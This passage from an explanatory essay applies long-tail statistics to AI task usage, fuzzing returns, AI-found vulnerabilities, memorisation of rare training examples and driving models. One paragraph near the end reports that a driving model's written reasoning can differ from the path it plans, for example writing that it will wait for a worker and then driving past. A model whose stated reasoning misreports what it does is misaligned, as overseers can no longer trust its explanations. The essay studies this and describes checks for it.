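If every repair works, each failure comes from a new fault, so the remaining failure rate corresponds to the unseen mass. The number of failures should then grow as t^(1/a), where t is running time, and the mean time to the next failure as t^(1−1/a). From the first row to the last, running time increased by a factor of 11.7, failures by 3.25 and the mean time by 3.65. The growth exponents are therefore 0.48 and 0.53, which both give a ≈ 2.1.

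The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mean times come from a model fitted to the same failures. The estimate from the count of failures also changes, from a = 1.7 between the 40th and 80th failures to 2.6 between the 80th and 130th. Some of that change is chance, but the tail may also get thinner further down. Other programs may behave differently. In the experiment that Butler and Finelli described, five repairs reduced one program's chance of failing about a thousandfold, which suggests a much thinner tail.

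### What people ask Claude to do

The largest counts are of work that people give to AI. Anthropic sorts samples of conversations with its Claude models by an American catalogue of occupational tasks and publishes the shares in its Economic Index. In the September 2025 edition, the least-used 80% of tasks accounted for 12.7% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer product, and 10.5% of requests through the programming interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

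The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 but only 19% in February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Coding was moving to the API, students in some countries were on holiday, and new users brought more personal questions. From August 2025 to February 2026, the top ten's share of business requests rose from 28% to 33%.

The 2025 edition also fits a straight line to a plot of log rank against log share for tasks that make up at least 0.1% of use. The slope is −1.13 for Claude.ai and −1.11 for the programming interface. The exponent a is 1 divided by the absolute value of the slope, so it is about 0.9 in both cases.

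The tail can't be as heavy as that suggests, because the shares in a power law with an exponent a below 1 soon add up to more than 100%. On the Claude.ai line they pass 100% at about the 800th task, but Anthropic's January 2026 edition counts over 3,000 distinct tasks. Use must therefore fall off much faster further down the list than near the top.

These figures are also an imperfect measure of how often people need a task done. Some tasks are rare because few people need them, such as negotiating circus contracts, which is Anthropic's example. Others may be rare because Claude can't do them well or lacks access to the necessary data, so people don't ask. If Claude improves, these tasks may become common even if people's work stays the same.

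Demand also varies through the year. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Earlier editions each sampled a single week, so they could easily miss such a peak.

Nearly every task in the February 2026 sample had already appeared in an earlier one, but this doesn't show that the unseen mass is close to zero, because the catalogue of tasks is fixed. The software has to put a request for unlisted work under an existing heading or leave it out. Anthropic also removes very small groups to protect privacy. When software forms the groups from the conversations themselves, each group needs at least 500 conversations, which in a sample of a million excludes any kind of request rarer than one in 2,000.

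### Splitting and merging types

How concentrated the requests look depends heavily on how one sorts them. The June 2026 report sorts conversations by what Claude produced, using a little over 30 categories. Explanations, documents and guidance alone account for 43%, more than twice the share of the ten most common tasks in February. Claude Code makes requests look less concentrated because it breaks a coding job into many small requests, which the software labels as distinct tasks. Coding has therefore grown as a share of business requests without making the top ten tasks much more dominant.

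Splitting types can change the exponent. Suppose an engineer sorts objects on the road into broad types whose frequencies follow a power law with a = 2. A colleague who thinks the rarer types are more varied splits the second type into two equal parts, the third into three, and so on.

| Broad type | Its share of encounters | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 61% | one type with 61% |
| 2nd | 15% | two types with 7.6% each |
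| 3rd | 6.8% | three types with 2.3% each |
| 10th | 0.61% | ten types with 0.061% each |

Each part of the k-th broad type now has a frequency proportional to 1/k³. About k²/2 parts are at least that common, so such a part has a rank j of about k²/2 on the new list. Since k grows as the square root of j, the frequency falls as 1/j^1.5, and the exponent drops from 2 to 1.5.

Both lists describe the same objects met by the same cars, but after a million encounters the unseen mass is 0.64% on the colleague's list and 0.07% on the engineer's. If the colleague had split the k-th type into k² parts, the exponent would be 1.33, and finer splitting would bring it closer to 1.

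Merging types has the reverse effect. Both lists describe the road accurately, but the engineer's suits a car that can handle every object in a broad type after meeting one, while a car that has to meet each variety needs the colleague's. The exponent therefore depends on how the car learns as well as on the traffic.

### Thin data and curves that look straight

Even if everyone agreed on the types, there would be few observations where they matter most. Over Koopman's billion miles with 1,000 surprises, the car would meet about 44 types if the true exponent, a, were 2, and it would meet about 22 of them only once. The share of types met once, here a half, estimates 1/a. With so few types, chance alone can move that share between roughly 38% and 62%, so the engineers could only say that a lies between 1.6 and 2.6. Even that range assumes that the frequencies follow a power law.

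That assumption is often doubtful. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman warned in 2009 that a straight line on a plot of logarithms is weak evidence for a power law, because other curves can look straight over a limited range. The usual alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the frequencies follow a bell curve. On the same plot it bends gently downwards, so its tail eventually gets thinner than any power law's.

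Anthropic's figures show how hard it can be to tell a lognormal from a power law. In a lognormal model of 3,000 tasks, the width of the bell curve can be set so that the least-used 80% of tasks get 12.7% of use, as on Claude.ai in 2025. The ten most common tasks should then have about 23% of use, which is what Anthropic found for that period. About 180 tasks should have a share above 0.1%, close to the roughly 170 given by the fitted straight line. A power law with a = 0.9, cut off at 3,000 tasks, fits the top ten about as well, but it gives the least-used 80% roughly 27% of use, more than double the real figure.

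In a lognormal list, the exponent changes with rank. In this example, the slope of the curve gives a = 0.7 around the tenth task, 1.0 around the 180th, and 2.5 around the 1,500th. Someone who could see only the 180 most common tasks would fit a line close to Anthropic's and expect an extremely heavy tail, but the remaining tasks become rare quite fast. Driving data could mislead in the same way, and for driving nobody has a list of 3,000 types to check the line against.

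## An experiment in parallel search: more machines looking for software bugs

Software testers can come much closer than carmakers to measuring how many more situations turn up when the search is a thousand times larger. A crashed test program harms nobody and a computer can run millions of trials in an hour, whereas nobody can put a thousand times as many cars on the road. One of the testers' main methods is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or deliberately corrupted inputs to make it fail.

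A fuzzer for a program that opens pictures might take an ordinary picture file, change a few bytes at random and check whether the program crashes. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches. If an altered file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. When many machines fuzz the same program, each can build on the useful inputs the others find, much as copies of an AI system pool their experience. By 2020, Google had been running fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines for over three years and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser this way.

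Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, pointed out that a fuzzer is in the same position as a naturalist collecting species. Each input is an encounter, and each bug, or each path through the program, is a type. The mathematics of unseen types therefore applies to fuzzing, where we can count what a search finds.

### Twice the machines, one more bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of processor time to fuzz nearly 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL. They did four six-hour runs on each of 263 programs from Google's public fuzzing service. They did 20 six-hour runs on each of another 25 programs, which each contained a known vulnerability, a bug that an attacker could use. They ran AFL on the last six programs for at least four days.

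They concluded that twice the machines find the same bugs in half the time. With 512 machines, LibFuzzer would take under a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine finds in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each doubling of the number of machines adds only about the same number of new bugs, so each further bug takes exponentially more machines. In eight minutes of fuzzing, 32 machines found about four more of the 25 vulnerabilities than one machine did. A straight line fitted to the counts against the logarithm of the number of machines accounted for 97% of their variation (R²). For the amount of code reached in the 263 programs, R² was above 99%.

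Böhme and Falk illustrate the law with an imaginary case. Suppose Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then runs 100 times as many, or 2.5 million, for a month and finds five critical ones. After Google has fixed them, an attacker with 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, would find at most five more. They also say that an attacker with only twice Google's 2.5 million machines would have a chance of about 15% or less of finding anything. That seems too low, because a doubling is 15% of the way to a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it should yield 15% of five bugs, or 0.75 on average. The chance of finding at least one would then be roughly even.

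Böhme and Falk simulated larger numbers of machines by dividing the recorded times, rather than actually running 512 or 250 million machines. If a fuzzer found a bug after 32 minutes, they counted it as a find after one minute on 32 machines. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and lose no time coordinating, which Böhme and Falk acknowledge is optimistic. The method also guarantees that doubling the number of machines halves the search time. The logarithmic growth is a real finding, but strictly speaking it is about how long a fuzzer runs rather than how many machines are used.

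A small preliminary experiment ran up to 32 fuzzers in parallel. When the fuzzers did not share their useful inputs, 32 of them reached hardly more code than 32 simple fuzzers that make no use of earlier inputs. Sharing greatly increased the amount of code reached, but each new piece of code still took exponentially more machines.

For some programs, returns fell even faster than the logarithmic law predicts, including three of the six tested with AFL when Böhme and Falk counted useful inputs. For Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. By contrast, coverage of the XML library LibXML2 suddenly began to rise faster. Böhme and Falk kept fuzzing it for three months, the equivalent of 2,880 machines for 45 minutes, and the finds followed one straight line and then another.

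### Why the finds grow logarithmically

The chance of finding a particular bug grows roughly in proportion to the number of machines while that chance is small, then levels off near 100%. If the bugs' frequencies are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each doubling of the machines makes roughly the same number of additional bugs likely to be found. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs whose frequencies spanned 32 halvings, and got nearly straight lines like those in their data.

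They call this spread of frequencies a power law, but it differs from the kind with a tail exponent a, where a hundredfold increase in inputs at a = 2 would find ten times as many types. Logarithmic growth comes from a thin tail, such as the halving list. A search with a heavier tail would keep finding new types more easily, even though "exponential cost" sounds like it describes a very heavy tail.

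### What remains after a long search

Böhme and Falk present their result as bad news for anyone searching for bugs. It also has a consequence for safety that is easy to miss. If the number of bugs found after n inputs is

A + B ln(n),

where A and B are constants, the next input adds B/n to it on average. When bugs are rare, this is also the probability that the next input exposes a new bug. The remaining risk per input therefore falls in proportion to exposure. The table shows a program in which each doubling of the inputs exposes one more bug, so that B is 1.44.

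| Inputs so far | Bugs found since the first million inputs | Further inputs needed for one more bug | Chance that the next input exposes a new bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 1 million | 1 in 690,000 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 1 billion | 1 in 690 million |
| 1 trillion | 20 | 1 trillion | 1 in 690 billion |

Going from a billion inputs to a trillion exposes only ten more bugs, but it also makes an encounter with a new bug a thousand times less likely. Finding new bugs takes more and more inputs because the remaining ones turn up so rarely.

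Good and Turing's estimator also works on fuzzing records, so a tester can measure this risk without relying on the logarithmic law. Böhme applied it to a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading pictures. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had followed 447 paths through the program exactly once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 1 in 142,000. Twelve hours later, after 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been followed exactly once, and the chance was 1 in 1.3 million. Doubling the number of inputs had cut the chance ninefold, much more than the logarithmic law would predict, probably because AFL was running out of paths it could reach. No input crashed the program all week. If every new bug lies on a new path, the chance of finding a new path is also an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug.

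That limit only holds for inputs like the fuzzer's. Ordinary users may open very different files, and an attacker tries many inputs. In the program in the table, an attacker who runs as many inputs as the defender already has will find one new bug on average, whether that number is a million or a trillion. With a hundredth of the defender's inputs, the attacker has about a 1 in 70 chance of finding one. With a hundred times as many, the attacker finds between six and seven on average. More fuzzing makes each use of the program safer, but it only protects against attackers if the defender runs more inputs than they do. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore restricts such estimates to an attacker who has no more resources than the defender and no better fuzzer.

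Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014) says that a company that cares only about cost should stop fuzzing when finding and handling the next bug would cost more than the expected damage from leaving it in. It predicts that state-funded attackers will continue past that point because they don't have to make a profit.

### How sure is the logarithm?

If the tail is a little heavier than the logarithmic law implies, the remaining risk falls more slowly than 1/n. Böhme and Falk's data can't rule this out. Under a power law with a = 3, the number of vulnerabilities found would grow as n^(1/3). A straight line against the logarithm, fitted at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 machines, would then have an R² of 97.3%, almost the same as they measured. But a thousand times the exposure would lower the risk only a hundredfold, instead of a thousandfold. Distinguishing the two curves clearly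 would require data over a much wider range of exposure.

The vulnerability counts have other limits. LibFuzzer stops at its first crash, so the count is the number of programs, out of 25, in which it has found a vulnerability. A fuzzer could find later bugs in the same program at a different rate. The vulnerabilities in these programs were also already known, so the count leaves out any that were too rare for anyone to have found. For the 263 larger programs, Böhme and Falk removed the starting files that the projects supplied, because with them the fuzzers soon stopped finding anything new. The curves therefore describe the early part of a search better than the late part, where the remaining risk matters most.

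Microsoft Research gives a more basic reason for caution. Suppose a program has 100 bugs that each show up in one input in 10,000, and another 100 that each show up in one in a billion. After a million inputs, a fuzzer has found all of the common bugs and almost certainly none of the rare ones, so the curve looks flat and the search looks finished. The chance that the next input exposes a new bug is then one in 10 million. After a billion inputs it is still one in 27 million, so a thousand times as many inputs have reduced it by less than two thirds. The tester could not have seen this coming from the first million inputs. The second straight line for LibXML2 may be a mild case of the same problem. In 2008, Microsoft engineers reported that even 27 million inputs had not flattened the curve for one of their fuzzers.

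### Different searchers

According to the Microsoft posts, how often a bug turns up depends more on the fuzzer than on the program. A team can run a sophisticated fuzzer for many millions of inputs until it finds nothing more, and the next day someone can find several good bugs with a new five-line fuzzer. So twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more bugs than one fuzzer running for a year.

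The posts don't include a measurement of this, but the logarithmic law makes it plausible. Suppose a fuzzer finds 20 bugs in its first month and one more with each doubling of its running time. Running it for another eleven months would add only three or four more. A different fuzzer that also finds 20 bugs in a month would add five, even if only a quarter of its bugs were new.

There is now some evidence from language models, which can look for bugs by reading a program's code. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test by the security company Echo, which gave three models the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Only one of these appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two, and 100 appeared in just one. The most expensive model cost $303 to run and produced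 the most valid findings, but a model that cost $22 found issues that the most expensive one missed. The security firm SRLabs tested four models and counted 53 categories of vulnerability, but all four models had only two of these categories in common. SRLabs had not checked that the findings were real, and one model examined only one of the two programs in the test.

Small overlaps also suggest that many issues remain to be found. The formula Böhme borrowed from ecologists, who use it to estimate the number of unseen species, can be adapted to three searchers. It gives (2/3) × 100²/(2 × 20), or about 170 further issues in Echo's projects, though an estimate from so few searchers is very rough. It is also unclear how much of the difference in findings comes from the models themselves, because two runs of the same model would also overlap little if each run found only a small random part of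 the issues.

Linux developers' experience suggests that similar searchers often find the same bugs. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained that different people finding the same bugs with the same tools had caused enormous duplication on its security mailing list. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* also quotes new Linux documentation according to which several researchers often report such a bug on the same day. Willy Tarreau, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), said the list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, most of them now correct. He added that duplicates were arriving daily for the first time, some from people whose tools may have differed slightly.

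The duplicates waste the developers' time, but they help predict whether further reports will contain new bugs. By Good and Turing's reasoning, if few of the bugs in a set of independent reports appear only once, the next report will probably not contain a new one. This prediction applies to the tools that produced the reports, and we can infer very little from it about what a different tool would find.

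### Reading the code instead of sampling inputs

Böhme and Falk also quote a security researcher who objected that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed, since a better method can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. The strongest support for this came when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

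If those five million runs were independent, the rule of three puts the flaw's frequency below one in 1.7 million such runs, which may well be true. A line of code can work for almost every input and fail only under a rare combination of conditions. A fuzzer has to hit that combination by chance, but a reader who understands the code can work out that it exists, however rarely random inputs produce it.

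Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the same distinction. Fuzzing covers some parts of the Firefox browser better than others, and the best human researchers find what it misses by reasoning about the source code. Mozilla says computers could not do this at all until a few months earlier. With an early version of Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox, a program that specialists had already fuzzed and examined for years.

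Most of the models' findings seem to be real. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6% were valid, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. People fixed the bugs much more slowly than the model found them. Of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to the projects' maintainers, 75 had been fixed by then.

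A new kind of searcher has escaped the logarithmic law that applies to fuzzers. It found the FFmpeg flaw, which the same fuzzer might never have found even on thousands of times as many machines. It is less clear whether the new searcher has escaped diminishing returns of its own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so increased spending may partly explain the surge in discoveries. Earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same budget.

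Epoch AI's best test case is curl, a data transfer program that is among the most heavily audited in the world. After its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This would be expected if similar searches had already found the easy vulnerabilities. Yet Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that reports were still arriving in large volumes that autumn. He considers their quality high but says that some are duplicates and that many polished reports describe ordinary bugs instead of vulnerabilities. So reports may be arriving as fast as before even if new vulnerabilities are being found more slowly.

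Settling this would take an experiment like Böhme and Falk's, in which someone runs one model on the same code repeatedly and counts the new valid bugs as spending grows. Mozilla is more confident, arguing that the defects are finite and that we can finally find them all. It has not seen the model find any bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. But Böhme and Falk's simulated list of 1,000 bugs was also finite, and a search could still take a very long time to reach the last one. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, which would add new bugs while the search continues.

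The FFmpeg flaw could also be found by reasoning, because everything that determined the program's behaviour was written in the source code. A driver or driving system trying to anticipate a rare situation on a city street has to reason from a much less complete description.

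## How trained models handle cases they have rarely or never seen

The coverage law assumes that a learner must see every type in training before it can handle it. That is true of Hutter's learner, which only stores examples, but neural networks also learn patterns that many examples share, so experiments are needed to find out how far the law applies to them. Most of these experiments use pictures and facts, because researchers can count how often a given animal or person appears in the training data.

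### The only example of its kind

Image classifiers typically reproduce the labels of 95% to 100% of their training pictures, including wrong labels, even when they label only 50% to 80% of new pictures correctly. They must therefore have memorised many individual labels, which textbooks treat as a fault. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that memorisation is necessary when the data have a long tail.

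In Feldman's theory, a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, for example one species photographed in foliage. All pictures in a subpopulation have the same label, so each subpopulation is a situation type. A model may be unable to label pictures from a rare subpopulation until it has seen an example. If a training set of n pictures contains only one example of a subpopulation, the subpopulation's true frequency may be around 1/n, and memorising the label will then help with later pictures. The example may instead be an outlier of a kind that will almost never appear again. One example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a model that ignores the outliers also misses the useful rare cases.

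Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 training examples and ten classes. The subpopulations' frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, which is possible because the list is finite. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, so by Good and Turing's estimator the unseen subpopulations have a total probability of about 17%. Even the best learner can only guess on these, and a guess among ten classes is right a tenth of the time, so its error rate is about 15%. The error rate of a learner that doesn't fit the one-off examples is about 7 percentage points higher.

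The theory can't show that real pictures come in such subpopulations, so Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for evidence in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training pictures. For every training picture, they could then compare the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

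Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training picture raised accuracy on a particular test picture by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. These pairs involved 888 test pictures, almost 9% of the test set, and 774 of those test pictures each depended on a single training picture. Feldman and Zhang then removed the training pictures in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and trained again. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test pictures fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the loss. Using the same method on ImageNet, a larger collection, they found such dependence in about 3% of the test pictures.

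Some of this comes from how people collected the pictures. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, although more than 80% of the pairs were weaker. Without the helpful examples, the networks still got 45% of the affected pictures right, compared with 1% for guessing, so they had learned a good deal from other pictures. The coverage law assumes that a learner fails completely on a type until it meets an example. That overstates the failure even for these pictures, which depended most on a single example.

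### Counting documents and pictures

Even language models, which learn from a large part of the web, tend to answer a factual question less accurately when few of their training documents are relevant to it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the relevant training documents for each of a set of trivia questions. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

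People who had the relevant Wikipedia pages in front of them did best on the rare facts, which is evidence against those facts being harder for some reason other than rarity. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell sharply where there had been many relevant documents. Where there had been few, both versions did badly, so the experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect for common facts than for rare ones. The document counts are also rough. Of the 300 documents the researchers read, only 60% had any relevant information, and 33% had enough to answer the question.

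In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar curve for pictures. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training sets and tested 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and the others generated pictures from text. Performance on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency, so each gain of the same size took several times as many examples. The relationship remained after they removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures.

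"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" introduces a test built from its 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for larger models. This comparison can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of difficulty. A tropical kingbird looks much like several other birds, and a model might confuse them even with plenty of examples.

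Collecting more data from the web fills such gaps slowly, because different collections have the same gaps. Kandpal and colleagues ranked questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five text collections, and the rankings were almost the same, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Much larger datasets can still help. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion picture-text examples. Scores on common Western-centred tests had largely stopped rising, but the models still improved on tests of less common cultural material.

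### Scale, reasoning and retrieval

More recent work distinguishes between facts that follow from a rule and facts that don't. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that a model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the comparison, but can't work out that *The Shining* was published in 1977. For arbitrary facts like this publication date, the coverage law holds almost unchanged. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower limit on a model's errors from the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data, which is Good and Turing's estimator.

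Larger models store more arbitrary facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, leaving out any whose answer a model could derive. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although by one estimate general ability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which makes the rise with size look smoother but doesn't explain why newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

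The most obscure facts in this test are things like the specialism of a researcher whose work has 10 to 50 citations. For better-known facts, the main problem is now recall rather than storage. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models a Wikipedia passage that broke off just before a fact, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first they couldn't reliably answer questions about a quarter to a third of them. Even among stored facts, those from the least-read fifth of the pages were much harder for the models to recall than those from the most-read fifth.

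Reasoning before answering helped most with rare facts. It recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those it hadn't stored. So reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it already learned in training. It also helps when a question reverses the order in which the source text states a fact. For example, a model may have stored the fact that the band Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club but fail to say who played their first show there. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when asked in the order of the source text and 74% in reverse, and reasoning cut this gap to two points.

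Reasoning helps less when a question has several correct answers and the model must give them all. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the share of complete answers to questions about obscure topics rose from 1.7% for a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters to 32% for one with 397 billion. Reasoning added between 0.7 and 4.4 points for the larger models and slightly hurt the two smallest.

Retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before answering, does not depend on what the model has stored. Kandpal and colleagues found that providing three paragraphs from a simple Wikipedia search removed most of the disadvantage on rare facts. But retrieval works only if the source library contains the needed information and the search finds it. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tests a retrieval system called SKIP on questions about pictures and examines 1,200 of its failures. In 26% of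 them, the person or thing in the question was missing from the library. In another 12%, the library had the information but the search did not find it.

The table compares scores for well-known and rare subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) measures the accuracy of long answers, and *CommonWhy* (2026) tests how well models explain events when the same everyday principles apply to famous and obscure subjects.

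| Task, with scores out of 100 | Model | Well-known | Rare | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling stored facts without reasoning | Gemini-3-Pro | 84.6 | 63.3 | Calderon and colleagues |
| Recalling stored facts with reasoning | Gemini-3-Pro | 95.9 | 83.4 | Calderon and colleagues |
| Factual accuracy of long answers | GPT-5 | 74–88 | 50–63 | *The Chronicles of RiDiC* |
| Everyday explanations | OpenAI o3 | 68.5 | 67.9 | *CommonWhy* |
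| Questions about pictures, with retrieval | SKIP | 74.3 | 41.2 | *Salient Knowledge Pathways* |

The gap in performance between common and rare cases almost disappears when the model only has to apply a familiar principle to an unfamiliar name, but remains wide when it needs a particular fact. Driving seems to depend more on principles, since a driver doesn't need to know the name of an animal to brake for it. But some of it depends on arbitrary conventions that a model has to learn, such as what a flashing light on a school bus means in a given state.

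### New combinations of familiar parts

Many rare situations are unusual combinations of common things, so a model that can understand a combination from its parts doesn't need an example of each one. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, using photographs whose objects had all appeared in a CLIP model's training data, but never all together. The models matched captions to these photographs about as well as to photographs of combinations they had seen. They were somewhat worse at matching photographs to captions.

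Models' performance on a new combination of objects depended on how often each object had appeared separately, and it was poor if even one of them was rare. The test used 945 nouns, which can form about 446,000 pairs. A model that had to see every pair in training would need to cover almost 500 times as many items as one that only had to see every object.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that how well CLIP recognises an object depends partly on what appears with it. They generated 200,000 pictures of a familiar object with another one, and compared pairs that often appear together in captions with pairs that rarely do, adjusting for how common each word is. CLIP recognised the main object 14 percentage points less often in the least usual 5% of pairs than in the most usual 5%. Larger models reduced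 the gap only slightly, from 14.8 points to 13.4.

The two results are compatible. Many of the combinations in the first study were ordinary scenes that happened to be missing from the training data, and a match counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten. The second study deliberately included odd pairings. A delivery robot next to an ambulance may be missing from a self-driving car's training data but isn't very strange, whereas an elephant in a bus lane is both missing from the data and strange.

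Rare examples can also help a model handle other kinds of cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument, suggesting that a model can combine memorised rare examples to handle cases it has never seen. Uzunoglu and colleagues found something similar when they trained language models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models produced more correct answers when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once, and the variety of the training data did not explain this.

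But such guesses are often wrong. In the theory behind these experiments, if a quarter of a model's plausible new proposals are true, it produces three false ones for every discovery. A chemist can test all four, and a proposal in mathematics can be even easier to check. While Uzunoglu and colleagues were working on their study, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and no training document could have contained that answer. A self-driving car, however, has to act on its first proposal, usually within a fraction of a second.

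### Driving models that reason in words

Some driving models now write a short explanation of the scene before they choose a path. Developers hope this will let a model that has never seen a mattress on the road still reason that it is an obstacle and that the next lane is free. NVIDIA built *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) on Cosmos-Reason, its vision-language model trained to reason about the physical world, partly with driving videos. NVIDIA then trained Alpamayo-R1 on explanations that link something visible in the scene to a specific driving decision. Alpamayo-R1 produces a plan in 99 milliseconds.

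The reasoning model planned up to 12% more accurately in challenging cases than a version that only predicts a path. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. NVIDIA says the gains were largest in rare, safety-critical scenarios, so reasoning seems to narrow the performance gap between rare and ordinary driving. These improvements are relative, however, and a 35% reduction may still leave far too many failures.

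Models have also been tested on rare scenes that Xu and colleagues collected from Waymo's logs. Human raters judged possible paths through each scene, and a model's score depends on how closely its path matches the ones they preferred. This is fairer than measuring the distance from the path the car took, because there is often more than one good way around an obstacle. The paper *Alpamayo-R1* reports that a reasoning model called Poutine won Waymo's 2025 challenge on these scenes.

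That is encouraging, but Poutine's developers also improved it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, so reasoning may not explain all of its performance. Because every scene in the test is rare, we also can't tell from the score how much worse the model drives there than on an ordinary street. The model also only proposes a path for a recorded scene, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes, as it would in a simulator or on the road.

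The model's written reasoning may also have little to do with how it drives, a problem reported in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. For example, a model might write that it should wait for a construction worker and then plan a path past the worker. NVIDIA says that reinforcement learning made Alpamayo-R1's reasoning and actions 37% more consistent, and it used more of this training for version 1.5. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes a direct check in which researchers replace the model's explanation but keep the camera images the same. If the new text calls for a different action and the planned path doesn't change, the explanation wasn't guiding the car.

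### How much exposure generalisation saves

A learner that generalises applies one lesson to several types of situation, in effect merging them. How much data this saves depends on which types each lesson covers. Suppose the frequencies of the types follow a power law with a = 1.5 and each lesson covers ten types. Suppose also that these ten are neighbours in the frequency ranking, so they are about equally common, and that they all need the same response.

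Merging neighbours has the same effect as multiplying the exposure by the size of the group, as with the groups of fifty types considered earlier. A learner that merges types in groups of ten therefore needs only a tenth of the exposure.

This factor of ten is the same for every tail exponent, but it helps less when the tail is heavier. Ten times the effective exposure divides the share of encounters that a learner can't handle by about 3.2 at a = 2, 2.2 at a = 1.5 and 1.2 at a = 1.1.

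The table shows how much the result changes with other assumptions about the merged types, all at a = 1.5.

| What one lesson covers | Share it can't handle after a million encounters | Encounters needed to reach 0.94% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the type itself | 0.94% | 1 million |
| Ten types, but only among the 1,000 most common | 0.94% | 1 million |
| Ten neighbouring types, throughout the list | 0.44% | 100,000 |
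| The most common type, then the next two, then the next three, and so on | 0.09% | about 10,000 |

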